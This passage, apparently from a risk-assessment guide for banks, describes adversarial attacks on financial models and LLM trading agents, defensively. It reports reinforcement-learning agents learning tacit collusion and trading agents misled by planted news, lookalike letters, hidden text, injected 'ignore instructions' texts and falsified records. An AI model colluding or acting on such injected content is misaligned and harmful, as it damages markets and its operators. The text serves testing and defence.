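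The attack uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. For each stolen card, the program picks values for the inputs it controls and submits the payment. It scores 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if not. It tries a wide variety of payments at first, then uses the scores to gradually concentrate on those that work. Lunghi and colleagues ran the attack against a random forest and a neural network (a model built from layers of simple weighted sums), each combined with a written rule that rejected extreme values. For comparison, they tested *mimicry*, in which the thief obtains a sample of genuine payments and copies its statistical pattern.

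The table shows the share of frauds that got through in their simulated card data. "Payment details only" means that the attacker could neither see nor change the histories of the card and the terminal.

| Model | Attacker controls | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Every input | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Payment details only | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
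| Neural network | Every input | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Payment details only | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The second and fourth rows are the most realistic. The random forest, which already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, let through about a quarter of the program's frauds however long it practised. The neural network let through 80% within the first 300 attempts. Oddly, the program did better against the neural network when it controlled fewer inputs, perhaps because it had fewer combinations to search.

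At Larkfield's invented prices, the thief pays £10 for each card, uses it once and resells the goods for £40, so he breaks even when 25% of his payments go through. Against the random forest, where 24% to 28% of payments go through, he would earn almost nothing. Against the neural network, he would spend £3,000 on 300 cards and resell the goods for £9,600. So the limits on real fraudsters may protect a bank very well or hardly at all, depending on its model.

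The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because the program learned the outcome of each payment immediately. A real thief also learns at once whether the bank has approved a payment, but the shop may cancel the order the next day, or the customer may report the payment before the goods arrive. Retraining the screening model can also make what the thief has learned useless.

The experiment also favours the bank because Lunghi and colleagues used data with equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent payments. The precision and recall they report imply that the random forest wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At Larkfield's volume, this rate would block around 40,000 genuine payments a day, compared with about 5,000 now. A real bank would have to set a more lenient threshold, which would let more fraud through.

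A gang could make this many attempts. Larkfield already sees about 1,000 fraudulent payments a day, so 300 more spread over a week would barely change its totals. An extra 4,000 in a week would raise the weekly total by more than half, and someone should notice.

Larkfield's assessor can therefore limit the number of attempts in her test. She gives a tester 300 past frauds that the model blocked and an offline copy of the bank's system that returns only "approved" or "declined". The tester may change the amount, time and shop, but not the customer's history, and gets ten attempts at each fraud. The result is an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. If 90 of the 300 frauds get through within ten attempts, the rate is 30%. She has to report the ten-attempt limit along with the rate, because the rate would probably be higher with a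 hundred attempts.

### Attacks on loan applications

Loan applicants rarely get hundreds of attempts, but they supply much of the data themselves. Some lie about their income, which would work against a written rule as well as a model. Others may improve their scores without lying, for example by paying down a credit card the week before applying and running the balance up again afterwards.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attacked three models that predict whether borrowers will repay: a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a more elaborate neural network that weighs its inputs against one another). They used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with investors. Their FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks had white-box access but could change only four figures: annual income,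 the ratio of debt to income, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, and the share of available credit in use. Their fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, needed no access to the parameters. It pushed randomly chosen values to their extremes and could also change the loan's purpose or the borrower's postcode.

Niewzwaag and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well each model ranked borrowers. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The transformer's AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.868 under FGSM and to 0.856 under DeepFool. They describe the damage to the three models as moderate.

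However, the damage looks worse when measured by the lender's decisions. The transformer flagged 75.9% of eventual defaulters without an attack but only 50.5% under DeepFool, so it accepted roughly twice as many of them. DeepFool moves each application only just past the threshold, so it can reverse many decisions while changing the ranking much less. An assessor who looked only at the AUC, which measures ranking, would underestimate the attack's effect on lending decisions.

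The changes may also have been larger than they sound. FGSM and PGD could move each figure by up to a tenth of its range in the data. If recorded incomes ran from zero to $250,000, an applicant could add $25,000 to their income, and a lender that asked for payslips might well notice. The experiment included no such checks.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) estimates what attacks like these would cost a bank, using a small neural network that scores credit risk. A PGD attack with white-box access made small changes to the inputs, which lowered the model's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and its accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3%. The portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units.

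That 5% is weak evidence. Expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the loan that the bank would lose, times the amount outstanding. The default probabilities seem to come from the model under attack. If so, the 5% measures a change in the bank's forecast, not in the money it would lose. The attack also aimed to cause any error, including making good borrowers look risky, which no applicant would want. A borrower who evaded the model would lower the forecast loss while raising the true loss. The paper is by a single independent researcher who does not name the dataset, and one of its references still contains a placeholder. Its method of translating model errors into money is useful, but a bank should not use the 5% in its own accounts.

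### Adversarial training and its limits

The standard defence is *adversarial training*. Engineers attack their own model, give the altered records the correct labels and add them to the training data. In mathematical terms, they look for parameters that minimise the average loss when an attacker has already made each record as misleading as he can:

choose parameters to minimise the average of [largest error over all permitted changes to x]

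The words "permitted changes" matter a great deal, because the engineers have to decide what an attacker might do before they train the model.

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested how far the protection extends. They replaced a fifth of the training data with attacked records and tried every attack on every version of the models. The table gives the share of defaulters that the transformer flagged.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
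|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With FGSM attacks | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| With a mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The second row contains a suspicious result. After training against FGSM, the transformer flagged far more defaulters when they attacked it than when they did not, and its AUC rose from 0.901 without an attack to 0.980 with one. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the inputs by a fixed amount, which the model learned to recognise. In their tests, the attack also seems to have altered only the applications of people who later defaulted, so any sign of tampering was a sign of default. An applicant who inflated his income by a different amount might leave no such sign.

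Training a model against one attack can make it perform worse against another. Under the DeepFool attack, the ordinary neural network flagged 75.1% of defaulters, while the version trained on FGSM attacks flagged only 62.9%. This is partly because the FGSM-trained version flagged fewer applicants overall, so a lender would need to reset its threshold before comparing the two.

Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results for the transformer. It restored performance under DeepFool to about its normal level and barely reduced performance when there was no attack. It did no better than ordinary training against salt-and-pepper noise at the threshold used. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same overall pattern on loans from a second platform, Prosper. A mixture is therefore a sensible default, but the researchers knew all the attacks in advance.

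Baviskar found a much smaller benefit. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the AUC lost to the attack. But it also made the model's probabilities more reliable, which would be useful to a lender that sets interest rates from them.

Lenders can also check the inputs. If a lender gets an applicant's income from an employer or bank account, the applicant cannot change it by typing a different number. This works even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they rely on falsifying that input. It slows every application, including those from the honest majority.

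### Attacks on company accounts

Investors and regulators use models to look for companies that manipulate their accounts. Some of the formulas are public, so a dishonest finance director has white-box access to those models without having to steal them.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) attacked the M-score, a widely used formula for detecting earnings manipulation. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight ratios that compare a company's accounts with the previous year's. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

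Crude fraud tends to raise the score. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million in each of two years, and customers owe it $10 million at the end of each. It then invents $5 million of sales in the second year and records them as unpaid. The amount owed rises from 10% to about 14.3% of sales. The formula multiplies the ratio of the second percentage to the first by 0.92, so this term alone adds 0.39 to the score. A company with a score of −2.1 would move to −1.71 and look like a manipulator.

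The attacker therefore has two conflicting goals: higher earnings per share and a lower M-score. Raff and colleagues wrote a program that searched for combinations of false entries and, at each step, gave more weight to whichever goal was lagging. They consulted accountants and a lawyer, and allowed only changes that companies have used in real frauds. A company could invent sales, move costs between categories, misstate its inventory, relabel long-term debt as short-term, or record maintenance as equipment purchases. Each false entry had a matching one where the accounts had to balance.

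The test covered 979 company-years of accounts from 402 companies that had committed fraud. The attack achieved both goals in 49% of company-years when it could change each item by up to 5%, and in 66% when the limit was 20%. A standard attack that only raised earnings achieved both goals in at most 13%, because it usually raised the M-score too.

Raff and colleagues summarise the result as earnings inflated by over 100% with fraud scores cut by 15%, but the earnings figure describes the more successful attacks. On average, earnings rose by between 33% and 58%, depending on how much the program could change. The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing each change by the average size of the old and new figures, rather than by the old figure, so that they could include companies that moved from a loss to a profit. On this measure, an increase of 58% corresponds to ordinary growth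 of about 80%, and any move from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, even if both are tiny.

A 15% cut in the fraud score may not be enough to escape suspicion either. It would take a company from −1.6 to about −1.9, below the warning level, but would leave a company at −1.0 well above it. Raff and colleagues counted any fall in the score as a successful attack, so their figures do not show how many companies would have avoided an investigation.

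They also tested whether the false accounts would get past a second fraud formula that the program had not used. With a limit of 20%, the accounts met all three goals in 37% of the company-years. When the program took the second formula into account, this rose to 62%. Keeping a formula secret would therefore help regulators somewhat, but a company could still get past it fairly often by practising on a public one.

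The attack only changes numbers in a report. Auditors may count the stock in the warehouse or write to the customers who supposedly owe money, and Raff and colleagues note that their method does nothing to defeat an audit. Like the employer who confirms an applicant's income, an auditor can obtain information that the attacker did not supply.

### Is an accurate model a secure one?

The experiments above show that a model that makes few mistakes can still be easy to fool, so the accuracy figures that suppliers often advertise are not enough to show that a model can withstand attack.

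In Lunghi and colleagues' simulated card data, the random forest and the neural network were both 89% accurate, with recall of 82% and 81% respectively. But when the attacker controlled only the payment details, the forest missed 28% of 4,000 frauds and the network missed 97%. A bank that compared only their accuracy would have had no basis for choosing the safer model.

A model's accuracy is an average over the payments in the test data, but a thief who finds a kind of payment the model misses can send only that kind.

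Accuracy is even less useful when fraud is rare. A program that approved every payment at Larkfield would be 99.9% accurate, because only 1,000 of the million daily payments are fraudulent. In Fok and colleagues' experiment, the logistic regression's accuracy stayed at 99% during the attack, even though the share of frauds it missed rose from 8% to 44%.

Switching to random forests is not enough to protect a bank. On the 2013 card data, Lunghi and colleagues' attack got 87% of its first 300 frauds past a random forest when the attacker controlled every input. A less accurate model is not safer either, since it misses more of the fraud that requires no skill. The assessor needs to measure both the error rate on ordinary payments and the attack success rate at the threshold the bank uses.

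### Faces, voices and documents

Many banks let people open an account from a phone. The applicant photographs an identity document and films her face. One model checks whether the document looks genuine, another compares the face with the photograph on it, and a third performs a *liveness check*, which estimates whether a real person is in front of the camera. Each model produces a score that is compared with a threshold, and an impostor has to pass all three checks.

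An attacker can impersonate a customer in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, he shows the real camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video playing on another screen. The camera may pick up clues such as the edge of the paper or reflections from the screen. In an *injection attack*, he bypasses the camera and feeds a false video stream into the software, as in the iProov case study in the ATLAS catalogue. This leaves no paper or screen to detect. If the liveness check asks him to turn his head, he can do so while a program replaces his face with the customer's in real time.

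The two attacks need different defences. To stop presentation attacks, the bank relies heavily on its model's ability to tell a mask from skin. An injection attack also involves ordinary software tampering, because the attacker must replace the camera feed or run the bank's app on a simulated phone. Engineers can make this harder with conventional checks that the app is unmodified and that the images come from the phone's own camera. Injection is therefore one of the few weaknesses in this section that a patch can partly fix.

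Testers use different error rates for face comparison and liveness checks. For face comparison, the *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the model wrongly accepts, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. For liveness checks, the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the *attack presentation classification error rate* as the share of attacks of a given kind that the system accepts as genuine. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks. With a stricter liveness threshold, the system accepts fewer attacks but rejects more genuine attempts.

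The words "of a given kind" are important. Suppose testers try each of six kinds of fake 150 times, and only the silicone mask succeeds, 15 times. The average error rate is 1.7%, but the rate for the mask is 10%, and an attacker who knows this will use a mask. Even the zero success rates for the other five kinds leave some doubt. A fake that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of never succeeding in 150 attempts, but an attacker who could try it 100 times would probably get through.

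An assessor can learn little about injection from any of these rates unless the testers tried it. A false match rate normally measures how often the system mistakes one ordinary person for another, but a deepfake is made to resemble the customer. Good results against masks and photographs don't show that the system can detect a false video stream either. The assessor should ask the supplier which attacks it tested, how many times it tried each one, and whether it tested injection on the same version of the app that customers use.

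Voice checks have a similar weakness. Some banks identify callers by comparing their voice with a stored recording. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at a British bank by playing an AI copy of his voice over the phone. One success on his own account doesn't establish how often the checks fail, but it shows that a fraudster with recordings of a customer might be able to use an AI copy of her voice instead of imitating her himself.

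There is little public evidence on how often criminals get past banks' identity checks this way. In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often in connection with forged identity documents. Its list of warning signs included a customer using a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check, which could indicate injection. The banks' reports cover only attempts that made someone suspicious, so they would miss a fake that passed as a real customer, at least until the account started receiving stolen money.

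### The Arup fraud

The best-known deepfake fraud in finance deceived an employee, not an identity-checking model. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. He was suspicious until he joined a video call where everyone else was a deepfake, made to look and sound like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million, or $25 million.

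In the Arup case, fraudsters used deepfakes to deceive a person. No model decided whether the faces were real, and Arup said that nobody had broken into its systems. Testing a face-recognition model would not have reduced the loss. The case therefore does not show that deepfakes can defeat identity checks, though people often cite it as evidence that they can.

The two cases also call for different controls. A bank opening an account for a stranger has to rely largely on the images and documents the applicant sends, so it has good reason to test its models against fakes. Arup already knew its chief financial officer, so the employee could have ended the call and phoned him on a number from the company directory. That would probably have exposed the fraud before the first transfer.

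## Testing models that trade or read market news

Unlike a card thief, who can change only his own payment, anyone who places an order on a stock exchange changes the data that other traders' models read. Those data consist largely of orders. Anyone with a social media account may also be able to change the inputs of a model that reads the news. An assessor therefore has to assume that strangers supply some of a trading model's inputs.

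### From a false order to a profit

Many trading models read the *order book*, the exchange's public list of offers to buy and sell a share at stated prices. Take an invented trading program that uses this formula:

forecast change in pence = 2 × (shares wanted − shares offered) / (shares wanted + shares offered)

The program buys when the forecast is above 1p. At first, buyers want 5,000 shares at £1.00 and sellers offer 5,000, so the forecast is zero.

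An attacker owns 10,000 shares and wants to sell them for more than £1.00. He places an order to buy 15,000 shares at 99p, just below the best price, so that nobody is likely to accept it straight away. The forecast rises to 1.2p and the program starts buying, which pushes the price up to £1.01. The attacker sells his 10,000 shares for £100 more than he could have got before the order, then cancels it.

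He needs £14,850 to back the false order. If other traders sell to him before he cancels, he owns 15,000 shares he doesn't want and loses £150 for every penny the price falls. He also pays fees. If the program buys only a few hundred shares, the price may not move. Traders call this trick *spoofing*. The United States banned it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and exchanges keep records of who placed and cancelled each order.

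Spoofing works on rule-based software too. Anyone who reads the formula above can see that a false order of more than 10,000 shares will trigger the program. When the program is a neural network that takes thousands of past prices as input, both its owner and the attacker have to search for orders that fool it. Those orders may not look like ordinary spoofing, which makes them harder for an exchange to spot.

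### Early experiments on market data

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) tested models on Nasdaq orders for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. The models read one minute of the order book and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or barely move ten seconds later. An attacker can't know what the market is about to do, so the researchers searched for patterns of extra orders that would fool a model under many different conditions. The models were vulnerable to small changes, and the search sometimes rediscovered spoofing, though no one had programmed it in.

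Researchers have measured the size of an attack by its cost to the attacker, the capital needed to place all the orders, and the number of shares relative to the rest of the order book. An assessor can use the same measures to record what an attack would cost.

The models were right only 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues point out that profitable models often beat guessing by only a few percentage points. They added the attacker's orders to a recording of the market, which is a more serious limitation because real traders might have responded by cancelling or changing their own orders.

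*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes an attack that alters market data on its way to the trading program. The same small change can be added to many different price series, and Nehemya and colleagues tested it on three prediction models with white-box and black-box access. Because the attacker places no orders, he needs no capital and can't end up with unwanted shares, but he has to get into the data feed. Conventional security, such as encrypting the feed and checking who sent it, is a good defence.

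### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013 a hacker group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within three minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion, as Wang and Saxena recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). The index recovered within minutes once it was clear the tweet was false.

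Nobody has established how much of the selling came from programs that read the tweet, though people often cite the episode as a case of programs trading on false news. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many such programs were involved. Three minutes is long enough for people to read a tweet and sell, and other programs may have sold only because prices were falling.

Planted news moved prices before such programs were common. In 2000, a fake press release cost Emulex, a US technology company, $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). Models may make these attacks faster or easier, but the 2013 fall alone isn't enough to show that they do.

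To profit from false news, an attacker normally has to take a position first. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), the people behind a false report about Farmland Partners, a US property company, had already shorted its shares, which means they had sold borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. Suppose an attacker shorts 10,000 shares at $50 and his story pushes the price down to $48. He makes $20,000, minus fees and the cost of borrowing the shares. If good news arrives first and the price rises to $55, he loses $50,000. His broker also has a record of the trade, and regulators treat planted stories as market manipulation under existing rules.

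### Altered headlines

Researchers fooled stock-prediction models with text before language models became widespread. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an attack that quoted an influential person's tweet with a word or two changed. The recent experiments also measure how false text affects trades and returns.

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a trading system that combined a neural network's price forecasts with headline ratings, from −1 to 1, by FinBERT, a language model for financial text. They *back-tested* the system, replaying past market data to see how it would have traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025 with $1 million to invest. It returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% without the headline ratings.

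In these tests, an attacker could alter headlines about one company on one day. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same, and 99% of the altered headlines no longer matched the right stock. The other added the words "losses and layoffs" in web code that a browser doesn't display, which reversed FinBERT's rating of 66% of headlines. On average, one day of altered letters lowered the final return by 3.7 percentage points, or about $37,000, and one day of hidden text lowered it by 3.2 points. The largest reduction from a single day was 17.7 points.

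The team repeated the tests with nine other language models. The table shows the results for altered letters. The average change counts rises and falls in the return the same way.

| Model | Return without attack | Average change in return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 3.9 points | 16.0 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 points | 17.7 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
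| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 points | 7.0 points |

A firm that chose the model with the best back-test would have picked FinLLaMA, one of the easiest to fool. But its return was 2.7 points higher than o3's over a single 14-month period, a difference that could easily be luck.

The losses from the attacks may also be partly due to luck. Rizvani and colleagues compared every attacked run with the same clean run. If that run included some lucky trades, almost any disturbance would tend to lower the return. A firm that repeats the experiment should also delete harmless headlines at random to see how much the return changes. The experiment measured only the victim's losses, and the attacker held no position, so it doesn't show that he would have made money.

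Cleaning the text stops some of these attacks. The team wrote a filter that changed the Cyrillic letters back, which stopped their first attack every time. It took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But an attacker could switch to other lookalikes, such as the vertical bar in "Goog|e". Of the four popular web-scraping tools the team checked, only one removed the hidden text, and none corrected the letters by default.

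### False news and false records

A text filter cannot remove a false report that contains nothing unusual. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) fed false news to trading agents in a one-month back-test on about 100 Nasdaq stocks. The test started with $5,000 and ignored fees. One agent, which chose its own tools and steps, returned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with false news added.

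A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.8% when given false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but in their other tests it returned 0.9% to 1.0% without an attack. Either the set-ups differed or the false news happened to help. Either way, one month's return is a poor measure of whether an attack worked.

Their most damaging attack falsified the second agent's internal records to show a constant holding of one stock, so the agent kept selling shares it no longer had. It lost 61% of its money as prices rose. An attacker would need access to those records, so password controls matter here too.

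Wang and Saxena's attacker had much less access and could only post text where a trading agent might read it. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap language model, to trade 15 US stocks. False news changed its decision in 62% of attempts, compared with 14% for texts that ordered it to ignore its instructions. A report that the chief executive had been arrested changed its decision on all 15 stocks every time. When the researchers removed the named source or the urgent wording, the same claim stopped working in their test.

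More capable models gave only limited protection. GPT-4o rejected fake tables of price indicators because they contradicted the real ones it had, but false reports of arrests and resignations still changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests across a mixture of attacks. Neither model could tell from the text alone whether a reported arrest had happened.

These changed decisions did not always cost money. Wang and Saxena also ran a two-month back-test on six stocks, with $10,000 of the account's own money and $10,000 of borrowing. One false story changed the final balance by an average of only $30 or $125, depending on its type. Repeated good news pushed the agent into buying and left it $1,309 better off on average, mostly because of one stock. Repeated bad news left it $309 worse off. An owner who watched only the profits might therefore not notice that an outsider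 was influencing the agent's trades.

The attacker could steer roughly $16,000 of orders with each story, but he had no money or broker account, so he couldn't profit from them. Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who traded ahead of the agents might make about $10 per agent. At that rate, fooling 1,000 agents would earn $10,000, before any losses from failed stories. They describe their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

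### What a back-test leaves out

A back-test can accidentally give an agent information from the future. If it matches headlines to prices by date, for example, an agent might trade at noon on a story published at 4 p.m. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that headlines seemed to predict the next day's return when matched by date, but not when replayed at the time of publication. Agents built on two different models also earned as much with no headlines, or with another stock's headlines, as with the right ones.

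This result is hard to reconcile with the large benefit from headlines in Rizvani and colleagues' back-test, although their system placed its orders only the following morning. A firm should test its own agent without headlines. If the agent earns as much without them, the firm can remove the news feed and, with it, the risk of false news.

The checks for leaks also need testing. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested its automatic check by planting four kinds of leak in a back-test covering part of 2026. The check found only one kind at first, but it found all four after the researchers moved its test dates to days on which the agents made decisions.

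Even without leaks, a back-test uses recorded prices, which don't respond to the agent's trades. If the agent sells, the price doesn't fall and attract buyers who think the shares have become cheap. An attack could therefore do more damage in a real market, where one agent's selling might prompt others to sell, or less, because traders who knew the story was false could profit by buying. A back-test with one small account can't show which would happen.

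### When many models sell at once

Wang and Saxena gave a position to three recent language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold everything after reading one fake headline, and they did the same when shown the false Emulex press release. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, and one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and the orders arrived at almost the same time.

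Agents can also make a crash worse without an attacker. When 400 agents used a model that sold as prices fell, a simulated crash the size of the one in May 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Limit Up-Limit Down, an automatic pause on US exchanges, stops trading in a share if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds, but it did not start in any of the 300 headline runs.

The number 400 means little outside the simulation, because the result depends on how much of the market the agents control and how closely their trades coincide. Robinhood, a US broker, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, but their owners may use different models, instructions and news feeds.

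Similar models are dangerous because they make mistakes at the same time. Suppose 100 firms each use a model that wrongly sells everything on 5% of days. If the mistakes are independent, about five firms sell on a typical day and others buy from them. If all the firms use the same model and data, all 100 sell on the same days, about one in 20. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can produce sensible prices even when many traders are naive, but that the argument for this assumes their errors are independent.

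Rule-based software can also sell in unison. In October 1987 many US funds used programs that sold as prices fell, which contributed to the crash. A regulator who reads such a program's rules can predict when it will sell. But two firms' learned models can share a weakness even if the firms have never exchanged code, and the firms may not know about it until both models sell.

### Can trading programs learn to collude?

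Trading programs might also learn to avoid competing with each other. Suppose two programs have information that a share is worth 90p more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by 0.3p. If each buys 100 shares, the price rises by 60p and each makes £30. If each buys only 75, the price rises by 45p and each makes £33.75. But if one buys 100 while the other buys 75, the one that buys 100 makes £37.50. They will therefore keep to 75 only if something discourages each program from buying more.

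Economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which traders used reinforcement learning. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that the programs learned to react too weakly to information, and so made higher profits than they would have in a competitive market, without any agreement, communication or intention to collude. As a result, prices contained less information and other people found it harder to trade.

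The programs reached this result in two ways. In the first, a program that bought too much faced aggressive buying from its rival in later rounds, so it learned that buying less was more profitable. This happened only when prices were not too efficient and the programs' information advantage was not too large. In the second, the programs shared a learning bias. For example, a program might lose money on a large trade through bad luck and avoid large trades from then on. If its rivals learn in the same way, they all become too cautious. The shared bias produced the same result even in efficient markets.

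A *market maker* is a trader who offers both to buy and to sell. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing simulated market makers learned to keep a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

There are good reasons to doubt that real trading programs behave this way. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the research, describes a study of trading that found several obstacles to using machine learning and no empirical evidence of collusion, though it suggested that collusion could become feasible. The review also notes that results may depend heavily on the learning algorithm, and that programs may struggle to learn in complex, changing markets. Real firms can also enter a market when they see unusually high profits, and they don't all use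 the same algorithm.

Fast trading lets programs punish a competitor quickly, and collusion may be difficult to prove when no one has agreed to anything. A firm can at least run its model against copies of itself and check whether the model trades less on good information than it would in a competitive market. Finding a tendency to collude in this simulation doesn't show that the model colludes on an exchange.

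### Testing a trading agent

Suppose Larkfield's investment team wants to give £1 million to an agent that reads news and trades shares. Before the agent trades with real money, the bank's assessor can test it on replays of 50 past days. She first runs each day twice, unchanged. If the agent's trades differ between the two runs on two of the 50 days, she knows how much of its behaviour is random.

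Then she changes one input at a time. She adds a false report with a named source, repeats it without the source, replaces letters in a company's name, and removes all the news. She also changes the order book within the limits of what an attacker could afford. Each time, she records how many trades change and the profit or loss. The false reports should look like ordinary news. In Wang and Saxena's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labelled as adversarial, but unlabelled items at the top of its news feed changed 46% of its decisions.

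Larkfield could also make the agent wait until a second news source confirms a report. In 2013 this would have delayed trades on the false tweet, because no other agency could confirm the explosions. The sources have to be independent, since two websites that copy the same agency will repeat the same mistake. Waiting also delays the agent's response to real news. Wang and Saxena recommend this kind of check but did not test it. They did test a design in which three analyst models reported to a fourth, which compared their reports before a trader model acted. This cut the attack success rate from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated each other instead, the rate was 74%.

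A position limit reduces losses even if the agent acts on a false report. If Larkfield allows at most £20,000 of trades based on an unconfirmed report, it would lose £2,000 if the share price fell 10%. An agent that put £800,000 into the same share would lose £80,000. The bank also needs a limit on the total across all such trades, because an attacker can publish stories about 40 companies. Both limits should use the broker's record of what the bank owns. The agent in Yan and colleagues' experiment would have stayed within a limit based on its own false records while its real losses grew.

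Finally, Larkfield needs a way to stop the agent without relying on the language model. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, an automatic freeze on orders and firm loss limits outside the model prevented the headline crashes and stopped the agents from deepening the 2010-sized one. Wang and Saxena found no such loss or position limits in the published code of seven trading-agent designs, although none of that code could place real orders. The assessor can test Larkfield's freeze by making the language model unavailable during a simulated crash, triggering the freeze and counting the orders that still get out. She should also check which orders it blocks, because a freeze on all trading would keep the bank from selling shares it already holds.

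## Checking training data, retraining and suppliers

A poisoning attack changes what a model learns, whereas evasion and false news leave its parameters unchanged. A poisoned model is therefore already compromised when it goes live. A bank can also poison its own model by feeding the model's mistakes back into the training data, or buy a model that someone else has poisoned. The assessor therefore has to find out where the training data come from, who can change the model, and what suppliers provide.

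### What the attacker can change

Zeng and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by what the attacker changes. An attacker can flip labels, so that the training data lists a fraud as a genuine payment, or alter features, the input values in each record, without changing the labels. An attacker can also insert new records, or tamper directly with the model's parameters or the updates that produce them.

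An attacker can do a lot of damage by changing only the labels in training data. Zeng and colleagues report that Kure and colleagues (2025) flipped a random 5% of the labels in an insurance-fraud dataset, and recall fell from 88% to 47%. Gallagher and colleagues (2022) instead chose which labels to flip in the training data for models that forecast stock and futures prices. They back-tested each training sample and swapped "buy" and "sell" on the least profitable ones. Flipping 10% of the samples increased losses by more than 130%. Few attackers could change this many labels, though, since 5% of a file of a million payments is 50,000 labels.

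Zeng and colleagues give a weaker financial example for features. Alfeld and colleagues (2016) made small changes to past natural-gas prices, which produced false spikes in a forecast on days they chose. The forecasting formula was fixed, so they changed the model's inputs rather than what it learned, which is closer to evasion.

Malicious training records can take several rounds of retraining to cause obvious damage. Zhan and colleagues (2024) added a few each time they retrained a model. Its error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. They used artificial data with only two inputs, so a bank shouldn't expect the same timing. But because the early changes looked harmless, it should still compare each new version of a model with one from a year ago as well as last month's.

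### How a missed fraud becomes a genuine payment

Larkfield's system labels every undisputed payment "genuine", including any theft too small for the customer to notice. Next month's model learns from that label and may give similar payments lower scores.

This can happen even if no thief is trying to corrupt the training data. Larkfield's model misses about 3,000 frauds each month. If customers never dispute 5% of them, about 150 enter the training data as genuine payments. A written rule that blocks payments above £1,000 doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same until somebody edits it.

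Suppose Larkfield retrains its model on 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are labeled "fraud", and a fraud ring adds 200 frauds that nobody disputes. Those 200 make up 0.02% of the data, too little to show up in the overall fraud rate. But about 17% of the 1,200 true frauds in the file now have the wrong label.

The effect could be larger still if the 200 payments are alike. Say the ring always spends £25 to £30 at newly opened online shops from new devices, and the file already held 100 payments of this kind, 90 of them labelled as fraud. A very simple model might score each kind of payment by its share of frauds:

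before: 90 / 100 = 0.9, so the bank blocks them

after: 90 / 300 = 0.3, so they go through

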